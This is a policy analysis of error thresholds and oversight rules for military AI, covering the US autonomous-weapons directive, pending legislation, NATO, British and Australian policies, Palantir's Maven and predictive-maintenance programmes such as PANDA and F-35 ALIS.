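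- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a device that jams enemy drones.

"Operator-supervised" means a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A saturation attack has too many incoming weapons for defenders to handle one by one. Materiel is equipment as opposed to people, although equipment such as an aircraft can have people inside.

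The exemption for crewed ships fits the threshold formula fairly well. A missile that gets through can kill much of the crew, so wrongly holding fire can do great harm, and mistakenly firing at an object usually does less harm than mistakenly firing at a person. The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify on those grounds, because the weapon is protecting a machine and the exemption applies even when the attack is not time-critical. If a robotic patrol boat mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and sinks it, the people aboard die.

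Neither exemption depends on what else is nearby. A ship's missile-defence system is exempt from senior review whether the ship is in an empty ocean or under a busy airline route. In the earlier invented example, that difference raised the threshold for firing from about 0.05 to 0.5.

The exemptions also depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on everything it can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out an entire mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. Used that way, they are semi-autonomous. Combatant commanders, who direct American forces in each region, need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. An operating procedure, rather than any physical limit, may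 therefore be what exempts a drone like this from two senior reviews.

### What counts as acceptable failure

The directive requires designers to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Its glossary entry on failure defines minimizing as reducing the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission. Designers therefore don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which would favour a weapon that never fires.

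The threshold formula rests on the same reasoning, because it also includes the harm from holding back. But the glossary treats the two kinds of mistake differently. It defines failure as any inability of the system to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, human error, jamming or an enemy decoy. By that definition, a defensive weapon that ignores a real missile has failed. However, the requirement for "acceptable levels" covers only unintended engagements, so ignoring the missile counts only as a setback to the mission's objectives.

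The directive does not define an acceptable level. Paragraph 2.3.b comes closest, making the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It gives no number, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since. Because the thresholds are listed among research priorities, they may be a long-term aim more than a standard that reviewers can apply today.

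The current directive requires officials to verify that designers have minimized failures, but not to record how much failure they accepted. It has good reason not to publish one number for all weapons, since ship defence and a strike on land can justify very different thresholds. But it could still set a method by requiring each programme to record the weight it gave to each of the two mistakes, the error rate that follows from those weights and the test results that support that rate.

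The glossary's definition of an unintended engagement is also unclear about misidentified targets. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Suppose software wrongly labels a bus depot as a missile store. An officer believes the label and selects the building, and a missile hits it precisely. Whether the strike was an unintended engagement depends on whether the officer intended to attack that building or the missile store it was supposed to be.

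### Four systems on the flow chart

A flow chart in the directive helps officials decide whether a proposal to develop or field an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system needs senior review. The weapon needs no new review if an earlier approval still covers it, if forces will use it only semi-autonomously, or if it meets one of the other three exemptions. Otherwise, both reviews apply. The table shows the result for four examples.

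| System | Does the directive apply? | Are senior reviews necessary? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's system that fires at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Yes | No | It defends a crewed ship against time-critical attacks and fires only at materiel |
| A munition that searches an area and picks its own tanks | Yes | Yes, both | A type of tank is not a specific target group |
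| Headquarters software that nominates targets for an officer to approve | No | No | It is not a weapon system |
| Software that forecasts which aircraft parts will fail | No | No | It is not a weapon system |

The ship's system would need both reviews if its designers removed the operator's ability to stop it, or if the navy also meant it to fire at people in the water.

The munition is a clear case when it searches for any tank of a given type, but other cases are harder. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected a specific group, but it is doubtful whether the drones may search for its members one at a time. As time passes and other vehicles enter the area, each tank they find is less likely to belong to the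 original formation. The directive reduces this risk by requiring weapons to keep to the commander's intended time and area, but it does not specify when the original selection expires.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so neither the chart nor the directive's testing rules apply to target-nomination software on a headquarters server, even if it influences a thousand strikes. The testing rules would apply if engineers built the same model into a drone, because the Department of Defense lists pointing out potential targets to an operator as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. The drone would still be exempt from senior review.

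Planning software is in a similar position. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, these agents do not clearly fit the directive's categories, which concern individual weapons. An agent that only drafts plans is probably outside the directive. If it could also order drones to attack, the agent and drones together might count as an autonomous weapon system, and officials would have to decide where that system begins.

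The directive clearly does not cover the parts forecaster, even when the forecaster predicts cracks in a helicopter's rotor. The directive was never meant to govern the danger of mechanical failure.

### Rules for software that is not a weapon

Other rules do reach nomination software and parts forecasters. The broadest are the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. The directive reproduces them and applies them to weapons, but they are worded for the department's AI in general. There are five:

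- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people involved understand the technology well enough, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
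- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Under the fourth principle, which bears most directly on error, a model's reliability depends on how it is used. If a language model drafts supply requests and also ranks strike options, a 2 percent error rate on supply requests doesn't measure how reliably it ranks strikes. The department would have to define and test each use separately.

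None of the five principles sets a number, and none expressly calls for more proof when the stakes are higher. An official could call both a boot-demand forecast and a target list reliable, whether they had been tested equally or one had been tested far more than the other. The directive assigns two offices to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", which suggests that its drafters did not consider the principles testable as written.

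Safety engineers can also apply MIL-STD-882E, the hazard standard, to any of these systems, and the directive requires weapon designers to follow it. The law of war applies to a strike whatever software suggested the target. The directive requires people who operate or direct the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with that law. It therefore applies to target-nomination software indirectly, when someone fires such a weapon on the software's advice. It regulates that person's conduct but not the accuracy of the advice.

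The White House's newer *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers all three functions. It requires national security agencies to test and evaluate every AI technology they adopt and to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. No probabilistic system could meet a strict reading of this definition, because every such system fails some of the time. In practice, somebody has to decide what "as required" means for each use, and therefore what failure rate is tolerable.

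NSPM-11 also called for more detailed rules. Within 90 days, two federal bodies were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems that would match the rules for civilian systems where appropriate. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, which would then be published "where appropriate". These documents could require different evidence for a parts forecast and a target nomination, but the memorandum does not require them to. It also rescinded the previous administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance.

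### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

The same memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest known public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it, since the memorandum does not require publication.

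The instructions leave open whether the update will loosen or tighten the rules. The new text must respect the chain of command and follow the White House policy on AI, which combines "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" with "rigorous" security and functionality measures. The drafters could cite this policy to justify shortening the senior reviews, or to justify keeping them and adding stricter tests. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed ahead of perfect alignment, which points towards shorter reviews.

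Views on the update differ. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that the Pentagon might move too fast and that taking people out of kill-chain decisions would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons and thought the 2023 version could be adapted to new technology. That trust has some basis, because a weapon that hits the wrong things also endangers its own side, but it has less where errors mainly harm foreign civilians. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the existing directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, so merely renewing it would not satisfy all of its critics.

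More weapons may soon need a decision under the directive. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and build uncrewed forces at scale. It aims for the command to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Many of these drones may be semi-autonomous and so exempt. But if many select their own targets, the same few officials will have far more designs and modifications to examine, and pressure to widen the exemptions or use waivers will probably grow.

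### Bills in Congress

Congress could put these rules into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing them on its own. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced one of them, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697), on 8 June. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and does not appear to have advanced as a separate bill.

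Schiff's bill keeps the two senior reviews but changes which weapons are exempt from them. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt only if it could not work autonomously. A drone like the Altius, which reportedly can, would need review even if its operators always made the final decision. Defensive weapons would also need review if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and officials would have to certify that the weapons could tell military targets from civilians. This would partly correct the directive's failure to account for a weapon's surroundings.

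The bill also has broad exceptions. It lifts most requirements from systems that defend against incoming munitions when there is no time to authorize each shot, as long as death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, so much target-nomination software would be exempt. For the weapons it covers, the bill requires "sufficiently accurate" outcomes before fielding but again gives no figure.

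The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The provisions on autonomy largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would write the directive's review process into law and specify part of what human judgment requires, including supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. They would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, the military also could not use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the draft covers some command software.

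The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help more in deciding how much error to tolerate than another general standard would, because reviewers could compare a weapon's test results with its record in use. To calculate an error rate, they would also need to know how often forces used each system. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to ensure that covered systems work against realistic enemies. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

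The House Armed Services Committee would extend controls to software that is not a weapon. Its version of the bill directs the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The text names operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (choosing weapons for each target). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" because many specialists check one another in conventional planning, whereas people can hardly see how an AI system reached its decision. William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, supported oversight but warned that restrictions would be difficult to loosen quickly enough as the technology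 improved.

The House passed its defence bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include AI safeguards. Neither chamber's provisions appear to have become law by early December.

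The House committee's wording would add specific guidelines for target-nomination software and many planning tools to the general rules that already apply to them. It would not cover a routine parts forecaster, because such tools aren't built to influence decisions on the use of force. A tool that forecasts how many aircraft will be ready for a planned strike comes closer to being covered, because commanders may use the forecast to decide whether to attack.

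## What do NATO and its members' rules add?

NATO's rules cover every military use of AI, from parts forecasts to target lists, unlike the American directive on autonomous weapons. In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO set out six Principles of Responsible Use as a baseline for its members, some of which already had principles of their own. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six.

### Six principles for every use

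The principles are general, and NATO does not explain how they apply to particular tools. The table shows a reasonable way to apply them to logistics software that forecasts failures or demand and to software that nominates targets.

| Principle | What NATO requires | For a logistics tool | For a targeting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply | Follow the rules on safety, purchasing and personal data | Support attacks only on lawful targets, with precautions to protect civilians |
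| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Name the engineer who may delay a repair because of a forecast | Name the officers who set the decision threshold and approve each strike |
| Explainability and traceability | Make applications appropriately understandable and open to review | Show which sensor readings led to a warning | Show which images and reports led to a nomination, and how old they are |
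| Reliability | Define each use explicitly, and test safety, security and robustness in that use throughout the system's life | Test on the right type of aircraft, in the climate where it will fly | Test on the expected terrain and against enemy decoys |
| Governability | Let people detect unintended consequences and switch the system off | Return to scheduled inspections if the forecasts go wrong | Stop new nominations and withdraw those that strike units already hold |
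| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Check that forecasts of demand for body armour account for women | Check that the model does not treat sex or ethnicity as a sign of hostility |

NATO's list of AI principles closely resembles the Pentagon's five. It mainly adds a separate principle of lawfulness and, under reliability, a reference to NATO or national certification procedures.

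The same principles can fit both tools because officials have to judge what is "appropriate". NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it promised "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. One official could decide that a target list needs far more testing than a forecast of demand for boots, while another could approve both after the same light test without clearly breaking any principle. Neither strategy sets a tolerable error rate, defines risk classes or requires more testing when a mistake could do more harm.

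### The unfinished certification standard

A certification standard could have made the principles more specific. In October 2022, NATO defence ministers agreed to create a review board, now called the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose first task would be to write such a standard. The board started work on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish the standard that year, according to NATO (2023). That November, David van Weel, a senior NATO official, still expected the board to meet the deadline, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023).

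NATO's strategy of July 2024 promised assessment templates, a network of test centres and a recommendation on best practice in certification, but it did not mention a finished standard. In November 2024 the British defence ministry wrote that the board was still developing the standard. As of early December 2026, NATO does not appear to have published one.

Even a finished standard would probably not set error rates. In its description of the board, NATO calls the planned document a process standard, meaning it would certify how a team builds and checks a system, not how often the system is right. It could still require more testing for some uses than for others, such as 300 trials without a failure for one tool and 3,000 for another. NATO's headquarters and agencies would have to comply, but member states could choose whether to use it. NATO also expects the leaders of its AI projects to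 assess their own work against the principles periodically, although they have an interest in a favourable result.

### How Britain grades risk

Britain's rules are more specific. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a mandatory policy that covers logistics, command and targeting. Its examples include object recognition for surveillance, software that develops courses of action, and logistics planning. It does not cover common office tools if their output carries little risk.

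Under JSP 936, every use of AI must have an overall rating for ethical risk. This includes the risk of physical harm, psychological harm and discrimination. Teams consider how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry, or ministers in exceptional cases |
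| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that holds the budget, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap tool can therefore need a minister's approval if its mistakes could do enough harm. For uses rated major or higher, the ministry also wants teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology. It pays special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and to novel and contentious uses.

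The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This has the same weakness as the American hazard standard's count of barriers, because a careless human check can lower the rating without lowering the risk. Suppose an officer's careful review would cut the rating of target-nomination software from severe to moderate. The Army could then approve the software without going to the second permanent under-secretary, even if the officer later approved nominations after a glance. The ministry could avoid this by letting human checks lower the rating only after tests had shown how many errors the officers catch.

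The public part of JSP 936 does not define what makes a harm severe or moderate, so outsiders cannot tell which rating target-nomination software would normally receive. Government scientists have built a toolkit that matches impact and likelihood to the approval levels, starting with a quick triage, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024).

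### What Britain says about wrong outputs

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence addresses error more directly than NATO's strategies or the American directive do. The ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate some incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and warns that forces might unnecessarily lose the benefits of AI if they allowed no errors. In some other uses the risk will be too great, and teams must not adopt AI.

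The ministry requires that confidence in a system be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", but declined to provide a scale of dependability. The rule is sensible because reliance can change while the software stays the same, as when mechanics stop scheduled rotor inspections because of the software's forecast.

Teams must also set performance targets for each operating context and show that the AI meets them. The greater the risk from failure, the more confident they must be that it does. JSP 936 gives no figures, but it says that if AI replaces people or older software, the team may be able to argue that the new system only has to be at least as good overall. The ministry's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a person planned the route.

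This gives a team a usable number if somebody has measured how often people get the task wrong. But software with a lower error rate than people can still make more errors in total if it makes far more decisions, so a fair comparison for targeting would have to cover total harm as well as the error rate.

Britain's rules for military aircraft come closer to grading AI by the consequences of its failures. The Military Aviation Authority (2024), which regulates these aircraft, tied how an AI system's reliability is assessed to how serious the failures it could cause would be. In a later notice, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) warned that some of these risks are hard to quantify and that the safety case, the documented argument that an aircraft is safe enough to fly, should reflect that uncertainty. An AI system that forecasts cracks in an aircraft could therefore face strict scrutiny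 even though it is used for logistics.

JSP 936 is still some way from full use. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state". The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, describes the work as "at a formative stage" and a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. It says that organisations manage risks at the lowest appropriate level, but it does not give the number of projects that received each rating, so the public cannot check whether the most dangerous uses reach senior officials.

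### Australia and the Political Declaration

Australia is not in NATO but works closely with several of its members. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers both warfighting and support functions. It requires controls "proportionate to likely and potential consequences", including unintended ones, but sets no risk classes, error rates or fixed levels of approval.

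Most of the judgement falls to an Accountable Officer, a named official who answers for a system at a given stage of its life. This officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations and make sure people supervise it appropriately. When the system passes from purchase to service, for example, the department must document who takes over. New weapons also need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

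The Australian policy states the principle behind tiered thresholds more plainly than NATO does, but it leaves each officer to apply it. Two officers could require very different amounts of testing for the same target-nomination tool and both claim to have been proportionate. Britain's ratings also depend on judgement, but a high rating at least takes the decision away from the organisation that wants the tool.

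Australia says its policy implements the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, among other commitments. States that endorse the declaration agree to ten measures. They should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses, test it rigorously within those uses, train people to resist automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. One measure separates uses by consequence, calling for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications". These include but are not limited to weapons, and the declaration does not define them any further, so a target-nomination tool or a rotor forecast might also qualify.

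The United States developed the declaration and presented it in The Hague in February 2023. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) explains that it is not legally binding. The declaration also creates no body to check what states do. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that by March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it and were planning three working groups.

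American support for such agreements has since become less certain. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at a military AI summit agreed to a separate declaration, but the United States and China did not (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The American decision did not cancel the 2023 text, which Australia cited a month later.

### NATO buys Maven

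On 25 March 2025, NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed its purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, American software that helps forces find targets. The purchase gave NATO a chance to show how its principles work in both command and targeting. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the system will help Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, with "intelligence fusion and targeting", planning and faster decisions.

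The announcement says the system lets commanders use AI "safely and securely", but it gives no test results or error rates and does not mention the six principles. NATO may have good reasons to withhold some of this information. For instance, if it published how often the software misses camouflaged launchers, an enemy would learn how well its camouflage works. But NATO could safely have said whether it had completed the risk assessment promised in its strategy, and which uses the assessment covered.

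The announcement also doesn't define those uses precisely enough to satisfy the reliability principle. "Targeting" could mean finding tanks in photographs or summarising intelligence reports, and a system might do one well and the other badly. Unpublished documents may define the uses more precisely.

NATO took only six months to buy the system after stating its requirements, and expected to start using it within 30 days of the announcement. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that speed "insane by defence standards" and said military software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then. American commands already used Maven heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). But heavy use does not establish an error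 rate, and results from a desert would be weak evidence of how well the software finds vehicles in a Baltic forest.

The system has spread since then. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, was training staff to use what it called the alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system. Janes quoted a vice admiral as saying NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". By July 2026 the system was fully operational for NATO, while the Netherlands was still evaluating it for its own forces, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a summary of a Dutch broadcaster's report. Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026) reported that Poland has signed its own contract for Maven.

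### When one member's report feeds another's decision

Allies share intelligence, so a report that one member accepted for a low-risk purpose can support another member's high-risk decision. Suppose one army reports every object with at least a 10 percent chance of being a missile launcher, because it uses the reports only to send a drone for a second look. It puts 100 reports on a shared map, and 40 are real launchers. An officer from another country, who would never knowingly strike on less than 99 percent, sees 100 identical symbols with no scores. If the officer takes them for confirmed targets and orders a strike on each, 60 of the strikes will hit something other than a launcher. Both countries chose reasonable thresholds for their own decisions, but the map did not show which threshold the reports had met.

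A high threshold can also cause problems, because the software then misses more real launchers. That might suit a country that wants few false alarms before it strikes. But an ally using the same map to plan a supply route could send a convoy down a road that looks clear, past a launcher the software missed.

If two allies run the same recognition model on the same photograph, an officer who sees both reports could mistake the second for independent confirmation. The risk grows as more members buy the same product.

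An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an invented scenario in which a partner's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't answer the question, and that in practice commanders follow whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. It finds that American, British and NATO policies use different words for human control, although the same law of war applies.

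Britain's JSP 936 requires a responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI and related data meet British policy before British forces use them. This works better for a system that Britain adopts than for a single target report that arrives during an operation. The Ministry of Defence calls the question of how to make partners' technical and ethical standards work together "a live discussion".

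The Cove's article proposes that an operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and a warning about any doubtful data. The commander would acknowledge each item before authorising a strike. The article also suggests a second approval for some recommendations, including those from partners. Both measures would help, but the commander in the scenario would still not know how often that model's recommendations are right when it gives a score of 0.94. The partner would have to supply its calibration test results and the test conditions before the operation began.

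## How much error can logistics bear?

AI mistakes in military logistics can kill, even though logistics looks like the safest place for armed forces to use imperfect AI. If a forecast overstates demand for boots, the extra pairs sit in a warehouse until soldiers need them, but logistics also covers helicopter parts and blood for field hospitals. The best-documented use of AI in military logistics is predictive maintenance, which forecasts part failures.

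### How predictive maintenance works

Mechanics can replace a part after it breaks, on a fixed schedule, or when data suggest that it will soon fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, uses a tyre to explain the choice. A crew that waits for the tyre to burst risks injuries and a damaged suspension. A crew that changes every tyre after 30,000 miles or three years throws away some good ones. Predictive maintenance aims to change each tyre shortly before it would fail, in four steps:

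1. Sensors record things like temperature and vibration, while repair logs record when earlier parts failed.
2. A model estimates the probability that a part will fail within a given period.
3. If the probability exceeds the decision threshold, the software sends an alert.
4. A mechanic inspects or replaces the part and records what they found, which gives developers data to improve the model.

The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA*, a page about its main maintenance software, describes two kinds of model for the second step. One learns from the failure history of a component type, and the other checks a particular component's sensor data for signs of wear.

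A failure probability means little without a time period. A pump with a 2 percent chance of failing in the next ten flight hours has about a 45 percent chance of failing in the next 300, if the risk stays constant. The useful period depends on how long a spare takes to arrive, which GAO says can range from days to years. A correct warning ten flight hours ahead prevents a breakdown, but the aircraft still can't fly if no spare is in stock.

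The fourth step is the hardest to do well. Once a mechanic has replaced a part, nobody can see whether it would have failed, so someone has to examine the old part for damage. A force that skips this inspection cannot count its false alarms. The force also needs to know which parts mechanics removed because of a forecast. In 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, recommended a standard way to identify them. If the records don't separate these parts from broken ones, developers may train the next model on data that list sound parts as failures.

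### What false alarms and missed failures cost

A false alarm wastes labour and sometimes a part. False alarms do much more harm when parts are scarce, and forecasting can make parts scarcer for a time because units ask for new ones before the old ones have broken. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker.

When spare parts are scarce, mechanics should require a higher probability of failure before replacing a part. In the earlier invented example, a needless replacement did 1 unit of harm and a missed failure did 9, so mechanics acted when the probability of failure exceeded 0.10. If the replacement uses the last spare and leaves another aircraft grounded, the harm from a needless replacement might rise to 6. The threshold would then be 6/15, or 0.40, and mechanics should ignore alerts between 0.10 and 0.40 that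 they would have acted on when spares were available.

Diagnosis without good software can be very wasteful too. According to Roza (2026), in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance*, the Air Force bought the C-130J transport without access to its detailed system data, believing the aircraft could essentially diagnose itself. It couldn't always do so, and airmen resorted to what they call "swaptronics", replacing the most likely part and then the next most likely, often at tens of thousands of dollars each. In one case they replaced every part in a system. A newer tool that airmen helped develop finds the cause by analysing the fault data, and Roza reports that it has saved $180 million. Such a tool doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth using. If mechanics pick the right part first 40 percent of the time, software that does so 70 percent of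 the time will still cut the waste.

Missed failures can be far worse. Sensors on an Apache attack helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. An Army commander told GAO that the warning may have saved two lives and the aircraft. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that they avoided 29 emergency landings by replacing cracked or contaminated bearings and other faulty parts in their H-1 helicopters.

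### What the American forces have measured

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that no service had fully implemented it on any weapon system it reviewed, and that none regularly replaced parts because of forecasts. The services did report benefits from limited use, including these:

| Equipment | Reported benefit |
|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in avoided costs over six years |
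| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | $100 million in avoided costs over five years |
| Navy F/A-18 fighters and related aircraft | About 80 percent fewer incidents in which pilots were impaired by problems such as lack of oxygen |
| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | $5 million saved in two years |
| Eight Air Force C-5 transports | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and $1.2 million avoided in under two years |

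The services supplied these figures themselves, and most had no measures designed to evaluate predictive maintenance. Army officials said they could not demonstrate cause and effect. The savings also don't measure how often the alerts were right. The closest figure in the review comes from an airline, which claimed that more than 95 percent of its alerts were valid. That figure measures precision, so it leaves out failures that produced no alert.

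The public record on the Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) has the same gap. The service made PANDA its official system for predictive maintenance in 2023. *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit earns Air Force System*, an Air Force announcement by Hardin, reports that crews of 16 aircraft types used PANDA and that it routinely produced over 30,000 recommendations and alerts, but gives no error rate. At the airline's 95 percent, up to 1,500 of 30,000 would be wrong, and at 70 percent, 9,000 would be.

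The Air Force has expanded the programme anyway. The vendor, C3 AI (2025), announced that the ceiling on its contract had risen from $100 million to $450 million, through October 2029. The company's chief technology officer said PANDA could increase aircraft availability by up to 25 percent, which is a seller's estimate rather than a measured result. Singsit (2026) reported in *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines* that the engine-repair company StandardAero also won an Air Force award in October 2026, to apply its forecasting tools to the F100-220, a fighter engine.

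Measurement has improved more slowly. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of the 16 recommendations in the 2022 review, according to GAO. The seven still open include adopting specific metrics and regular monitoring in the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force. The Navy, which has gone furthest, now tracks maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and has a dashboard for the results. These are good measures of whether maintenance is improving, but setting an alert threshold also requires counts of false alarms and missed failures.

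Weak records elsewhere make the benefits harder to measure. Sandboxx's *Air Force underestimates aircraft maintenance delays, government watchdog finds* quotes a review of the Air Force's large repair depots, where the system for tracking delays had no category for unplanned maintenance. Staff also often revised target dates after finishing the work, so some late jobs appeared to be on time. With such data, the Air Force would struggle to show that better forecasts had reduced delays.

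### Bad data and the F-35

The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when logistics software works from bad data. Its Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) manages maintenance, spare parts and training. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes a problem that lay more in the system's records than in any forecasting model. Certain parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, and ALIS clears an aircraft to fly only if all these records are in order.

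At one base, 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 arrived without their records. Users at another location told GAO they had between 0 and 400 problems with records each week over six months in 2019. ALIS therefore gave false positives, signalling that crews should ground aircraft that mechanics knew were safe.

Squadrons adapted by trusting the system less. At the location with up to 400 problems a week, leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. Staff also kept their own spreadsheets, and users at one site estimated this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. They warned that they could miss something critical in a spreadsheet, or ignore a real fault because they were used to dismissing alerts. One commander generally required his mechanics to resolve data problems before a flight but said his squadron would fly regardless in wartime.

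Distrust can undo much of the benefit of an accurate detector. Suppose software catches 95 of every 100 real faults, but after months of false alarms mechanics act on only 60 percent of its alerts. They will fix 57 of the faults, so the squadron misses 43 percent even though the software misses only 5 percent. Lowering the threshold to catch two or three more faults could leave more of them unfixed if the extra false alarms led mechanics to ignore even more alerts.

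A force can regain its crews' trust in a maintenance system. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance on a destroyer, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. Engineers corrected the algorithms and coached the crew for a second trial on the same ship, and the crew acted on more of the alerts, according to GAO. For the F-35, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin agreed in 2020 to invest nearly $70.6 million in fixing the faulty records, Defense Daily reported.

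The number of flying days lost to the bad data is harder to establish. In 2020 the Pentagon had no performance measures for ALIS and did not know how its problems affected the readiness of the whole fleet. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The challenges it names include heavy reliance on contractors and a lack of spare parts, which even a perfect forecast would not have supplied, so software alone does not explain the fall.

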